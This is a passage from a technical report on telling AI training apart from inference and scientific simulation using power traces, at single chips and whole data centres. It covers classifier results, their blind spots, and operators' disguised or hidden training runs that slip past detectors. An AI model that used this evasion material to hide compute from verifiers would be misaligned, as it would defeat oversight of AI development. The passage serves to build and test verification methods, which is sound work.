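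The optimizer update in training has about the same intensity. For each weight, Adam, the most common update rule, performs around 14 operations and moves 28 bytes if all its numbers are 32-bit.

| Work | Number format | Operations per byte | Highest possible rate on an A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4,096-square matrices | 16-bit | 1,365 | 312 trillion per second |
| Decode for a single request | 16-bit | 1 | 2 trillion per second |
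| Optimizer update with Adam | 32-bit | 0.5 | 1 trillion per second |
| Simple stencil | 64-bit | 0.5 | 1 trillion per second |

The break-even point of 153 applies to 16-bit arithmetic. In double precision, an A100 performs only 9.7 trillion operations per second without using its matrix units, so the break-even point for the stencil is about 5. The stencil's arithmetic intensity is still only a tenth of that. In terms of what limits the chip's speed, decode for a single request therefore resembles a conventional climate code more than it resembles training, although decode and training use the same weights and, on paper, the same matrix algebra.

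Decode moves up the slope when a company serves many requests together, because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. A batch of 100 raises the intensity of this part of the work to about 100. Patel and Singh point out that attention, where the model looks back over earlier tokens, does not benefit, because the chip has to read a separate store of intermediate results for each request. In Llama 2 7B, a small language model, this store takes 2.1 GB for a request with 4,096 tokens, while the weights take 13.4 GB. With seven such requests, the chip reads more data for attention than for the weights. Decode in large batches therefore mixes work from both sides of the break-even point.

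The break-even point also differs between chips. *GQLA* (2026), which proposes a new form of attention, puts it at 295 operations per byte for Nvidia's H800 and 31 for the H20-3e, a chip for the Chinese market with faster memory but about a seventh of the arithmetic speed. An operation with an intensity of 100 is therefore memory-bound on the H800 but compute-bound on the H20-3e. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of language-model inference, has to model each GPU separately for this reason. To predict how a program loads a chip, a verifier has to know which chip it is.

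The roofline model predicts speed but does not directly predict power. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text on laptops and small devices, warns against assuming that memory-bound decode draws less power than compute-bound prefill. Memory, its controller and the connections on the chip stay busy during decode, and they account for a large part of a GPU's power. Two programs with very different arithmetic intensity can therefore differ less in power than in operations per second.

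### What limits climate simulations

The largest published climate runs match the stencil estimate. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, simulated the atmosphere, ocean, land and carbon cycle on a grid with a spacing of 1.25 km. They used up to 20,480 of Nvidia's GH200 "superchips", each of which combines a GPU with a conventional processor, on the German supercomputer JUPITER. The work won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, according to Giuffreda (2025), in *A Win for Climate Science*. (The Gordon Bell Prizes are the best-known awards for large scientific computations.)

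Klocke and colleagues describe their model, ICON, as limited by memory bandwidth. The equations for each grid cell are fairly simple, and each cell depends closely on its neighbours, so the chip spends its time moving values instead of computing. They estimate that the most demanding part of the atmosphere code used about half of the GPUs' peak bandwidth, based on a run on 128 superchips with the same amount of work per chip.

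The two processors in a superchip could together draw 1,000 watts, but on JUPITER they share 680. Klocke and colleagues consider the lower limit fortunate for a climate model, because a memory-bound GPU does not need its full power budget. Large matrix multiplications on the same GPUs would probably reach it.

Other parts of ICON are even less like matrix multiplication. The land model consists of many tiny computations, and starting them took so long that the land and vegetation code ran eight to ten times faster once the GPU could replay a recorded sequence of them. In one step of the ocean model, all the processors must repeatedly exchange data with very little arithmetic in between. The ocean model ran on CPUs while the atmosphere model ran on GPUs.

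A smaller code, which simulates shallow-water flow such as floods, shows the same pattern. *Towards Portability at Scale* (2025) reports tests of the code on four supercomputers with chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The code's main routines lay along the sloped part of the roofline on all four, although some moved closer to the compute-bound side on the Nvidia machines.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. One finalist for that year's climate prize was SD3, a weather model from a Chinese company that covers the globe at 1.5 km resolution and simulates 205.7 days of weather per day on 24,576 accelerators. 赵 (2026), in *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围*, reports the model's speed but not what limits it. The limit is likely memory, because SD3 is a conventional numerical model.

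### Scientific work that does multiply dense matrices

Some scientific programs fit the argument much better. If every part of a system interacts with every other part, the equations form a dense matrix. Solving *n* such equations takes about 2*n*³/3 operations on *n*² numbers, so the arithmetic per number grows with *n*. Solvers handle the matrix in blocks, and most of their work is multiplying these blocks.

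The program that won the main Gordon Bell Prize in 2026 ran much closer to its machine's peak speed than a stencil code can. It calculated how electrons behave in a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* (Swayne, 2026) describes the work as the first classical solution of this problem at exascale, meaning at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. The program sustained 1.456 × 10¹⁸ double-precision operations per second on 20,480 nodes of the Lingsheng supercomputer, or 58.9% of the machine's peak, according to *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (赵, 2026). On an A100, the simple stencil could reach only about 10% of the double-precision peak even if it used all the memory bandwidth.

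第一财经's *问鼎戈登·贝尔奖 曙光8000实现超算应用新突破* (2026) reports that the same calculation represents the state of the electrons with a neural network. Such programs adjust the network's weights until the energy of the state is as low as possible, so they are simulations that work by training a model. A verifier could therefore correctly classify the power trace as training but wrongly suspect the operator of building a language model.

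AI weather models are a more common case. A developer trains a neural network on records of past weather, and the network then produces forecasts by inference, without solving the equations of the atmosphere. In a power trace, this work appears only as training and inference, not as a third kind of work. In *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a climate scientist describes a field in which new possibilities appear from week to week. Some climate work also uses dense matrices without neural networks. The US laboratory ORNL announced that the 2024 climate prize went to the developers of an emulator, a statistical model that imitates the output of climate simulations. The heaviest step in fitting it is factorizing a large dense matrix.

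Even conventional double-precision work can run as the kind of arithmetic that AI uses. Newer AI chips devote most of their circuits to 16-bit and smaller formats, so programmers have found ways to do double-precision multiplication on those circuits. One method, the Ozaki scheme, splits each 64-bit number into pieces of a few bits, multiplies matrices of these pieces on the chip's 8-bit integer units, and adds up the results with the right weighting. Splitting each number into eight pieces gives 64 matrix products, of which about 36 are large enough to matter. The chip therefore performs dozens of 8-bit matrix multiplications in a row, the same operation it uses to run a language model in 8-bit format.

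Simulation in general does not reduce to dense matrix multiplication, but a growing part of scientific computing does. These exceptions matter to a verifier out of proportion to their share of all simulations, because an operator could claim that an activity it wants to hide is one of them.

### Size, format and data values

The second step of the argument is nearly right. The purpose of a calculation makes no difference to the transistors, but the power depends on the voltage, the clock speed and the numbers in the matrices as well as on size, format and hardware.

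The values in the matrices affect power draw, but this doesn't help a verifier much. Nobody has identified a pattern of values that distinguishes training from other workloads, and two training runs on different data could differ from each other as much as one of them differs from a simulation.

A more serious difficulty is that matrix size and number format depend on what the program does. Single-request decode multiplies a matrix by one column, while training multiplies it by thousands. Climate codes often use 64-bit numbers, and AI training uses 16 bits or fewer. These differences can show up in the power. When Ardestani and colleagues tested 8-bit matrix multiplications on a GB200, those with fewer than about 1,500 operations per byte ran at nearly the same speed at every power limit tested. Those with more operations per byte slowed down when the limit fell. So even among dense multiplications,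 the dimensions help determine whether a chip runs into its power limit. An observer might therefore be able to tell different uses apart, even if power depends on size and format and not directly on use.

However, use and power are only loosely connected. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a compute-intensive and a memory-intensive implementation of PageRank, a method for ranking the pages in a network by their links, on the same data. It also found that inference with Llama 3.1 8B, another small language model, drew little power with a batch of eight requests but fell into a group of higher-power programs with larger batches. In both cases the program's use stayed the same while its demands on the chip changed.

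### From single multiplications to whole traces

The argument is weakest where it infers identical traces from identical multiplications. A GPU program is a sequence of kernels, short routines that the main processor starts on the GPU. Between kernels, the GPU may wait for data from other GPUs, for the main processor, or for a user's request. The trace records the power of each kernel, the order of the kernels, and the pauses between them.

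Suppose that a multiplication kernel draws 700 watts and a waiting GPU draws 100. A program that runs this kernel for five-sixths of every second and waits for the rest averages 600 watts. A second program draws a steady 600 watts. A meter that reports average power once a minute gives the same reading for both, but one that takes 20 readings a second shows a pulse in the first trace and a flat line in the second. A third program that repeatedly runs the same kernel for five seconds and then waits for one also averages 600 watts, but its pulse is six times slower than the first program's.

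Jain and colleagues measured the power draw of an MI300X, an AMD GPU, every one or two milliseconds while it ran Llama inference and LSMS, a program that calculates the properties of metals. Llama inference began with about a second of prefill, followed by a little over two seconds of decode with a different power pattern. LSMS used the GPU only to invert matrices and did the rest of its work on the main processor, so the GPU sat near its idle power of about 170 watts for most of the time and then drew a burst of power well above its rating. Each cycle of idling and bursting took tens of seconds. Both programs do dense matrix work on the GPU, but their traces are easy to tell apart by eye.

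The resemblance returns if the order of the readings is ignored. To predict how programs respond to limits on clock speed, Jain and colleagues counted how often each program's power fell into each of a series of ranges and compared these distributions. They used only readings of at least half the GPU's rated power, which removes the idle periods of LSMS. LSMS then falls in the same group as both Llama inference with larger batches and programs for molecular dynamics and shock waves. The closest match for another language model, Qwen1.5-MoE, was a simulation of quarks, at a distance of 0.01, where 0 means that the two distributions have exactly the same shape. The common argument is close to the truth for distributions like these and for averages, but it fails for traces because they keep the order of the readings.

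Gargiulo and Kulp came close to directly testing whether similar kernels produce similar traces. For each of 17 language models, they recorded training and inference at the same batch size. The inference runs consisted only of forward passes, with no decode, so both kinds of recording included the same large multiplications. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, four of which only multiplied matrices in a loop. Their classifier used the signal's pattern but not its overall strength, and it still separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, which involves little matrix multiplication and during which the signal became quieter and shifted to lower frequencies.

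The test included 25 non-AI workloads, but none was a complete scientific simulation and only four were matrix loops, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles dense solvers. A classifier can also mistake inference for training. When Kimpson trained one on Gargiulo and Kulp's data, including their recordings of disguised training, and applied it to new recordings, it labelled every window of declared prefill as training. The new recordings came from a different set-up, which may be part of the reason, but prefill is also the phase of inference with the most arithmetic per byte, so it is the most likely to resemble training.

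Simulations also run in regular cycles. At its top speed, ICON simulates 145.7 seconds of weather per second. The atmosphere advances in steps of 10 simulated seconds, so the GPUs complete nearly 15 steps per second, and the ocean and atmosphere exchange data about every four seconds of real time. On 2,048 superchips, the smallest number that could hold the model, there are about three steps per second and 18 seconds between exchanges. In their simulated data centre, Kimpson and colleagues gave large training runs between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second. ICON's rates fall outside that range, but a simulation with a different grid or number of chips could easily fall within it. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects a regular schedule, not training itself.

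Two quite different workloads can also have exactly the same trace. Kimpson and colleagues note in their study of energy and operation counts that a fall in the operation rate can cancel out a rise in the energy per operation at every moment. But the common argument depends on the stronger claim that training, inference and simulation actually have the same trace when operators run them in the ordinary way, and the recordings contradict that claim.

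### How much information a trace can hold

Another argument for the same conclusion counts bits. Kimpson and colleagues' simulated data centre produces traces of 300 seconds with 20 readings per second, or 6,000 readings. The main workload draws up to 850 watts in the units of the simulation, and the meter adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4 watts. No load between 0 and 850 watts can have a standard deviation above 425 watts, so by Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, one reading carries at most

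½ log₂(1 + 425²/4²) ≈ 6.7 bits

and the whole trace at most about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. A real trace carries much less, because each reading is partly predictable from the ones before it.

A trace holds far too little information to specify a model. The weights of Llama 3 8B take up 16 GB, or 128 billion bits. Even if every bit of every trace described a new part of the weights, collecting them all would take 3.2 million traces, or about 30 years of continuous metering. Programs are smaller but still too large. Klocke and colleagues reduced the computational core of ICON's atmosphere to about 1,400 lines of code. At 40 characters per line, that is roughly 450,000 bits, eleven times the most a trace can hold. Compression would narrow the gap, but the core is only one part of the program.

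The limit is less strict for a probe on a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings contain about 50 million readings each. Most of the useful signal lies below 20 kHz. Capturing it would take only 40,000 readings per second, but even that rate could produce more than a million bits in five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite attacks that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from chips' physical signals. The counting argument therefore works for slow meters at a distance from the chip, but we can conclude little from it about fast probes attached to the chip.

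Even with a slow meter, the argument addresses a question that a verifier seldom has to ask. Writing out a model takes billions of bits, but answering "is this training?" takes only one, and picking out one program from a list of 1,000 takes ten. A trace with room for 40,000 bits has more than enough capacity for either. It may still lack the relevant information, since two kinds of work with identical traces would be indistinguishable at any length or sampling rate. Only measurements of real programs can show whether that information is there. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, no published study had quantified how often a power-based detector would mistake other work for training, but several experiments measured such errors later that year.

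### The version that survives

A dense multiplication draws the same power in a language model as in a model of the atmosphere if the dimensions, number format, data values, chip and clock speed are the same. Without the order of the readings, a total, average or histogram is often not enough to tell which model was running. A slowly sampled trace also cannot determine the program or the set of weights.

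A verifier can still recognize the workload class when the trace shows the order in which kernels run. But the signs that make this possible, such as a low-power optimizer update or a pause for communication, come from how developers currently write software and build clusters. No physical law makes different kinds of work produce different traces, so each sign is only as reliable as the tests supporting it, and only for the chips and programs those tests covered.

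## Telling kinds of work apart at a single chip

Supercomputer centres tried to identify programs from their electricity use years before the AI experiments of 2026. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to find users who run forbidden programs, such as cryptocurrency miners, on scientific machines. Between 2015 and 2017 they put one sensor on the electricity supply to a rack of 36 servers with conventional processors and recorded the current 120 times a second while the rack ran standard test programs. Their classifier identified three of ten programs perfectly but recognized only 3% of the samples from one that solves linear equations. It often confused that program with another that drew an almost constant current and so had no pattern to recognize.

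A classifier can use GPU readings to distinguish between neural networks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, collected 3,430 training jobs that used 26 networks, with seven readings per GPU, including power. Using a minute of readings from the middle of a job, their best classifier identified the right network 93% of the time. With the first minute, the best result was 83%, perhaps because loading data looks much the same for every network. But the test used the same 26 networks that the classifier had learned from, and every job was training, so the result doesn't show whether a classifier could tell training from other work.

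Other studies grouped jobs by how much power they drew and how strongly it varied, which produced groups with similar computational intensity. *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024) sorted about 60,000 jobs on the US supercomputer Summit into 119 groups, using power averaged over ten-second intervals. Most aerodynamics jobs and most machine-learning jobs fell into the same broad category, compute-intensive work at high power. Ten-second averages also remove everything that happens within a typical training step.

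Jain and colleagues grouped programs by their power readings, ignoring the order of the readings. Their method put language-model training in the same group as a large quark simulation, but put a smaller version of that simulation in a different group. This grouping predicts the effect of clock-speed limits well, with an average error of 4% in power, but it discards the timing, which a verifier needs to identify the workload class. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp instead kept the timing and discarded the power level.

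### 930 recordings of one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp used their probe on one H200 to record 930 five-second traces of genuine work. Their 17 language models had between 4 and 21 billion weights. Fifteen were dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and two were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each model during inference and during three kinds of training. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight of an existing model, low-rank adaptation adjusts only a small set of added weights, and gradient accumulation processes several small batches before each optimizer update. They repeated every recording ten times and loaded the model afresh each time, so that nothing left over from an earlier run could reveal the kind of work. This produced 170 traces of inference and 510 of training.

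The other 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, also recorded ten times each. One was the idle GPU. The rest were short programs that repeated a single operation, such as sorting, copying memory, generating random numbers or computing Fourier transforms. A few of these operations also occur inside neural networks, so "non-AI" means an isolated operation in a loop. Four of the programs repeated matrix operations, using both 16-bit and 8-bit formats.

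### Thirty numbers without the power level

Gargiulo and Kulp reduced each trace to 30 numbers, or features, none of which depends on the absolute strength of the signal. Most of the features describe the spectrum, meaning how the signal is divided between slow and fast fluctuations. For 14 of them, Gargiulo and Kulp split the frequencies from 20 Hz (20 cycles per second) to 8 MHz into bands and calculated each band's share of the total:

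share of band *j* = *S*ⱼ / (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*₁₄)

Here *S*ⱼ is the strength of the fluctuations in band *j*, measured by the square of the current. Doubling the current throughout the recording would quadruple every *S*ⱼ and leave the shares unchanged. Eight more features summarize the spectrum in other ways, for example by its centre and spread.

The remaining eight features describe the envelope, a smoothed curve that follows the strength of the signal in steps of two milliseconds. They include how often and how regularly the envelope repeats, the fraction of the time the signal is quiet, and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the envelope divided by its mean. Doubling the current leaves all eight unchanged too.

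The classifier therefore identifies the workload class from the shape of the power trace rather than its level. If it had used the level, it might have learned only that training drew more power than inference on this GPU, a rule that would fail on another chip or with a different power limit. Because the features exclude the level, a verifier can use them to identify what kind of work the chip did, but not to estimate how many operations it performed.

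Shape and intensity are not fully independent, though. Dividing by the total amplifies the noise when the signal is weak. In Kimpson's recordings of an idle H200, interference from frequencies above the equipment's range may have been up to 13 times as strong as the signal within that range. Features taken from recordings of an idle chip could therefore reflect the measuring equipment more than the chip.

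Gargiulo and Kulp used random forests to classify traces from their features. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features ("Is more than a third of the signal below 200 Hz?"). Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the recordings. One forest predicts whether a trace shows AI work. If it does, a second predicts whether the work is training or inference. The same two-stage design also worked on Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry.

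### What the scores mean

A classifier can do well on the recordings it was trained on by memorizing them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore divided the models into five groups and tested the classifier on each group in turn after training it on the other four. They repeated this with four different divisions and two random seeds. The classifier was never tested on a model it had been trained on. The training and test models were still much alike, since all 17 were language models of moderate size.

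Accuracy, the share of traces that the classifier labels correctly, averaged 96.6%, or about 32 errors in 930 traces. A classifier that labeled every trace as training would be right 54.8% of the time, because 510 of the 930 traces came from training.

Accuracy can hide poor results in small classes, so Gargiulo and Kulp also reported the macro-averaged F1 score. It combines two measures for each class. Precision is the share of the traces labelled as that class that really belong to it. Recall is the share of the traces in the class that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

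F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. Macro-averaging weights the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work equally, so the 170 inference traces count as much as the 510 training traces. A classifier that labels every trace as training has a precision of 0.548 and a recall of 1 for training, which gives an F1 of about 0.71. Its F1 is zero for the other two classes, so its macro-F1 is only 0.24. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.955.

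The chance that a flagged chip is really training depends partly on how common training is, so neither score measures it. Suppose a classifier catches 97% of training and wrongly flags 3% of everything else. If a verifier checks a million recordings and one in a thousand shows training, the classifier would produce 970 correct flags and nearly 30,000 false ones, so only about 3% of its flags would be right. In Gargiulo and Kulp's collection, where more than half the traces are training, the same error rates would make over 97% of the flags right.

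The scores also cover the bare matrix loops, but only 40 of the 930 traces came from them. If the classifier can tell these loops from language models, it is plausibly because a model alternates large multiplications with smaller operations that mostly move data, while a loop repeats one kernel.

### The dip during the optimizer update

The optimizer update, the clearest sign of training, is memory-bound, so how long it takes depends on how much data it moves. In *FORGE*, a paper on a more efficient way to do this step, Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues (2026) count roughly a dozen arithmetic operations per weight in the usual update rule, and 16 bytes of memory traffic per weight when the numbers are in a 16-bit format. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, that is about 96 billion operations and 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory traffic.

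An H200 could do the arithmetic in under two milliseconds. Moving the data takes much longer. Kukreja and colleagues measured a practical maximum of 4,252 GB per second, and a well-optimized standard version of the update reached 61% of it, or about 2,600 GB per second. At that rate the update lasts

128 / 2,600 ≈ 0.05 seconds

The dip in the supply current should last about as long.

The update's share of a training step depends on the batch size. In Kukreja and colleagues' test, each step processed 512 tokens and lasted 134 milliseconds, so the update took more than a third of it. Gargiulo and Kulp processed 4,096 tokens per step with most models. With eight times as many tokens, the forward and backward passes need eight times as much computing, but the update still changes each weight once. By this estimate, a step would last about 0.7 seconds and the update would take roughly 7% of it.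 A five-second recording would contain about seven dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the depth of the dip by averaging the envelope over 20 milliseconds at a time, finding the lowest of these averages, and comparing it with the typical strength of the signal:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median of the envelope)

The depth is zero if the signal never changes and 0.6 if it falls to two-fifths of its usual strength. The forward and backward passes are fairly flat, so their depths are near zero, while the update usually has a larger depth.

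A GPU that briefly has nothing to do also produces a dip, so a dip's depth is not enough to identify an optimizer update. During an update, most of the remaining signal is below 10 kHz, while an idle pause leaves mainly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore counted a dip as an update only if more than half of its signal was below 10 kHz.

### How fast the probe has to be

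The probe took 10 million readings a second, far more than the task required. Less than 0.5% of the signal was above 20 kHz during the forward pass, the backward pass and inference, and about 1.5% during the optimizer update. The differences between these phases were clearest below 200 Hz. Kimpson, who recorded a much smaller model with the same type of probe, found that 99.3% of the variation in a training trace was below 20 kHz.

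Kernel duration probably explains part of this. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second needs about a third of a millisecond to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. If the chip changes kernels about that often, its load changes roughly 3,000 times a second. A whole training step takes longer, usually a sizable fraction of a second.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested lower sampling rates by thinning out the readings and training the classifier again:

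| Readings per second | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 1.2 million | 95.8% | 0.944 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

The lowest rate gave better results than the next one up, so differences of two or three percentage points probably mean little. Taking 38,000 readings a second allows cheaper equipment and smaller recordings, but it is still thousands of times the likely rate of a rack or building meter.

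### Work missing from the recordings

All 930 traces come from one GPU, where each workload ran alone in a continuous loop. A commercial chip might switch between users, wait for requests, or run several programs together. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the signature to carry over to other hardware, since telemetry classifiers have worked on several GPU types, but they didn't test this.

They also made sure every training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update. For gradient accumulation, they chose the number of small batches so that a full cycle fit in the recording. A run that goes longer than five seconds between updates could produce recordings without one. The high accuracy applies to recordings long enough to include an update, the most recognizable part of training.

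All the inference was prefill-style, so the scores don't measure how well the classifier handles decode, which takes up much of a chip's time when it serves a language model.

The collection also lacks complete simulations, such as climate models. Its non-AI programs do include some of the building blocks of simulations, such as Fourier transforms and multiplication by sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero. Some simulations have a quiet phase in every cycle, when they exchange data or write results to disk. The classifier might mistake that phase for an optimizer update, or it might tell the two apart from the spectrum, and finding out would require recordings of such simulations.

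### Prefill on another set of recordings

Kimpson trained two versions of the classifier on Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces in November 2026, and one of them labelled all of Kimpson's prefill as training. Kimpson's own recordings used the same GPU model and type of probe, but a slower digitizer and a single small language model with 168 million weights. Kimpson used 25 features instead of 30.

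Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether a classifier could detect training under four disguises, each unseen by the classifier before the test. It detected training at least 99% of the time for three of the disguises and 48–88% of the time for the fourth. Adding a check for the dip in power during the optimizer update raised detection for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training throughput by 28–69%.

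One of Kimpson's two versions learned only from the genuine work, while the other, the hardened version, also learned from the recordings of disguised training. Both then had to label five-second windows from the new recordings:

| Kimpson's recordings | Labelled as training by the genuine-work version | Labelled as training by the hardened version |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
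| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| One hidden training run | 0% | 100% |

Both versions classified ordinary training and decode perfectly, even though the published traces contain no decode. The hardened version found the hidden run but also mislabeled every window of legitimate prefill as training. The other version was nearly right about prefill but missed the hidden run entirely, although it caught two others. Kimpson points out that a verifier could not tell in advance from either classifier which of these results to expect.

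An average over all inference windows would have hidden the problem with prefill. There were five times as many decode windows as prefill windows, so the hardened version wrongly flagged only 16.7% of inference windows overall, which was under the 20% limit Kimpson had set for the test. At a company that runs prefill and decode on separate chips, the same classifier would raise constant alarms on the prefill chips and none on the decode chips.

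The errors on prefill are odd, since all the inference in the published traces was prefill. Training the classifier on disguised training runs probably moved the boundary between the classes, so that more kinds of work counted as training. Model size may also matter. A model with 8 billion weights performs nearly 50 times as many operations per token as Kimpson's, so a forward pass over the same amount of text takes far longer and repeats at a different rate. The features that describe the trace's rhythm would then have values that were absent from the classifier's inference examples.

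Differences in equipment may have contributed too. When Kimpson tested the method on Gargiulo and Kulp's traces, with 25 features and a lower sampling rate, accuracy was 90.8% and macro-F1 was 0.891, well above the 0.306 from randomly shuffled labels but below the published scores. The new recordings also lacked a filter to keep out high-frequency interference, so features above about 10 kHz were not strictly comparable.

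But equipment can't be the whole explanation. Kimpson recorded another 300 traces following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, this time with the same GPU and probe as the test recordings, and trained another classifier on them. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.933 on the kinds of work it was trained on. With its alarm threshold set on decode and idle recordings, it still flagged all of the prefill and found only 0.6% of the windows of the hidden run that the genuine-work version had missed. A high score on one collection of workloads therefore poorly predicted performance on another, even on the same chip.

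A classifier tested on the same Kimpson prefill it had been given as examples flagged only 4% of it. Examples of legitimate work seem to help a great deal, but they have to cover everything an operator is likely to run. Kimpson's preferred method needs only recordings of the declared work, not examples of training. An hour contains 720 five-second windows, so a 4% error rate would produce about 29 false flags an hour on a chip that does only prefill, and the 2.4% rate of the genuine-work version would produce about 17. A verifier could wait for several flags in a row before raising an alarm, but this helps only if the errors don't come in clusters.

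## Finding a training run in a facility's power

A verifier could hardly put a probe on every GPU in a large data centre, but a meter on the building's supply records only the total power and misses much of the detail that gives training away on a single chip. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews the evidence on how data centres behave as electrical loads. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply holds the input current for one or two cycles of the mains, so a whole facility needs about 50 milliseconds to change its draw. The meter therefore misses changes from one kernel to the next, which often take less than a millisecond. It could easily miss the dip during the optimizer update too, which lasts about 50 milliseconds in a model with 8 billion weights. Slower rhythms can still show up in the total, as long as many chips share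 them.

### How fluctuations add up

Suppose that *N* chips each draw power that fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation of σ watts. Let *c* be the correlation between any two of them, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they are independent. The standard deviation of their total power is

σ√(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*c*)

If the power draw of each of *N* chips has standard deviation σ, their total power has standard deviation *N*σ when the chips move in perfect step. It is only √*N* × σ when they vary independently, because a rise in one chip's power often coincides with a fall in another's.

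Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, of which 10,000 train one model in step and 90,000 answer users' requests. The power draw of each training chip fluctuates by 100 watts, and that of each other chip by 200 watts. Together, the training chips fluctuate by 10,000 × 100 watts, or 1 MW. The other chips, if they are independent, fluctuate by √90,000 × 200 watts, or 60 kW. The training run's fluctuation is about 17 times as large, although the run uses only a tenth of the chips and each training chip fluctuates half as much as each of the others.

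This advantage depends heavily on the other chips being independent. If the correlation between them were just 0.01, their total would fluctuate by 1.8 MW, more than the training run does. A surge in demand that reaches every server could cause such a correlation, but surges usually build up over minutes, and a verifier can filter out changes that slow.

Small-scale measurements so far agree with this picture. Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 2 to 16 servers with four H100s each and trained an image generator on 1 to 16. In both cases, the standard deviation of the total power grew in proportion to the number of servers. If the servers' power had varied independently, going from 2 to 16 servers would have raised it by a factor of 2.8 instead of 8. The largest run used only 64 GPUs, and the standard deviation also includes slow changes, such as pauses to test the model.

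The shape of the total power trace also depends on how the developer divides the work among chips. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, four H100s that each held a full copy of a model and processed different data had closely aligned traces, so their sum had nearly the same shape as the trace of one GPU. When each GPU held different layers of the model, the GPUs took turns computing. Large runs usually combine both arrangements, so the total power of a run on *N* chips may swing by less than *N* times the swing of one chip.

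*From Servers to Sites* simulated an inference site with 240 servers by combining models of individual servers, fitted to measured traces. The standard deviation of the power, as a fraction of its average, was 0.583 for one server and 0.127 for the site. If the servers' power had varied independently, the site's figure would have been 0.583/√240, or about 0.04. Most of the remaining variation probably comes from the daily rise and fall in demand, which all the servers share and which is far too slow to look like a training step. The racks did not peak together because the simulation gave each server its own stream of requests. Requests in production can be more strongly correlated, which would weaken the smoothing.

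### The cadence of a training run

In synchronous training, all the chips compute, exchange gradients, and start the next step together. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled the resulting power swings to test whether they could set off oscillations in the electricity grid. In their model, a training run goes through 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second. The chips compute at high power for 55–80% of each cycle, and then their power drops by about 30% while they communicate. Cycle length varies randomly by about 10% from step to step. Fine-tuning is slower, at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles per second, and its power drops by about 80%. Ko and Zhu took these values from published measurements of GPUs and servers because no operator had released data from the kind of facility they modelled.

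A run that draws 100 MW while computing would therefore drop by about 30 MW roughly once a second. Other estimates are larger. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s, but it assumes that the chips fall all the way to idle power. If their power fell by 30% instead, the swing would be about 23 MW.

The shape of the cycle matters as well as its depth. If the power alternates between two levels that differ by *D*, and spends a fraction *d* of the time at the higher one, then the part of the signal that repeats exactly at the cadence is a sine wave with amplitude

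(2*D*/π) × sin(π*d*)

With *D* = 30 MW and *d* = 0.7, this is about 15 MW. If the chips spent 95% of the time computing, it would be only 3 MW. Efficient training software is designed to communicate while it computes, and Ardestani and colleagues plan their cluster on the assumption that it does. The best-engineered runs might therefore be harder to find than Ko and Zhu's model implies.

There is some field evidence that such rhythms reach the grid. Cheerla describes a yearlong record by Dominion, a Virginia electricity company, that showed a swing repeating about 0.40 times a second. Engineers first took it for a grid stability problem, but it came from a data centre's work cycle. This rate is below Ko and Zhu's range for training and within their range for fine-tuning. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) puts the cycles of large training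 runs at 0.05 to 1 per second, so some may take 20 seconds. One cycle per second is typical, but many runs could be much slower.

Ordinary inference has no fixed cycle of this kind. Vercellino and colleagues measured a four-GPU server while it answered a steady stream of requests. Its power levelled off near 2.8 kW at 25 requests per second, with occasional sudden drops. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, the timing of requests affected inference power more than any other factor. Sparse or bursty requests let the GPU fall idle, which widened its usual power range from about 20 to 1,100 watts. The timing of these large swings depends on the users.

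### Simulated traces with a drifting cadence

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues developed a way to detect the cadence at a facility's meter. They tested it only on simulated traces. For the training traces, they used Ko and Zhu's model and added a slow drift in the cadence. Every step has to wait for the slowest GPU, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours.

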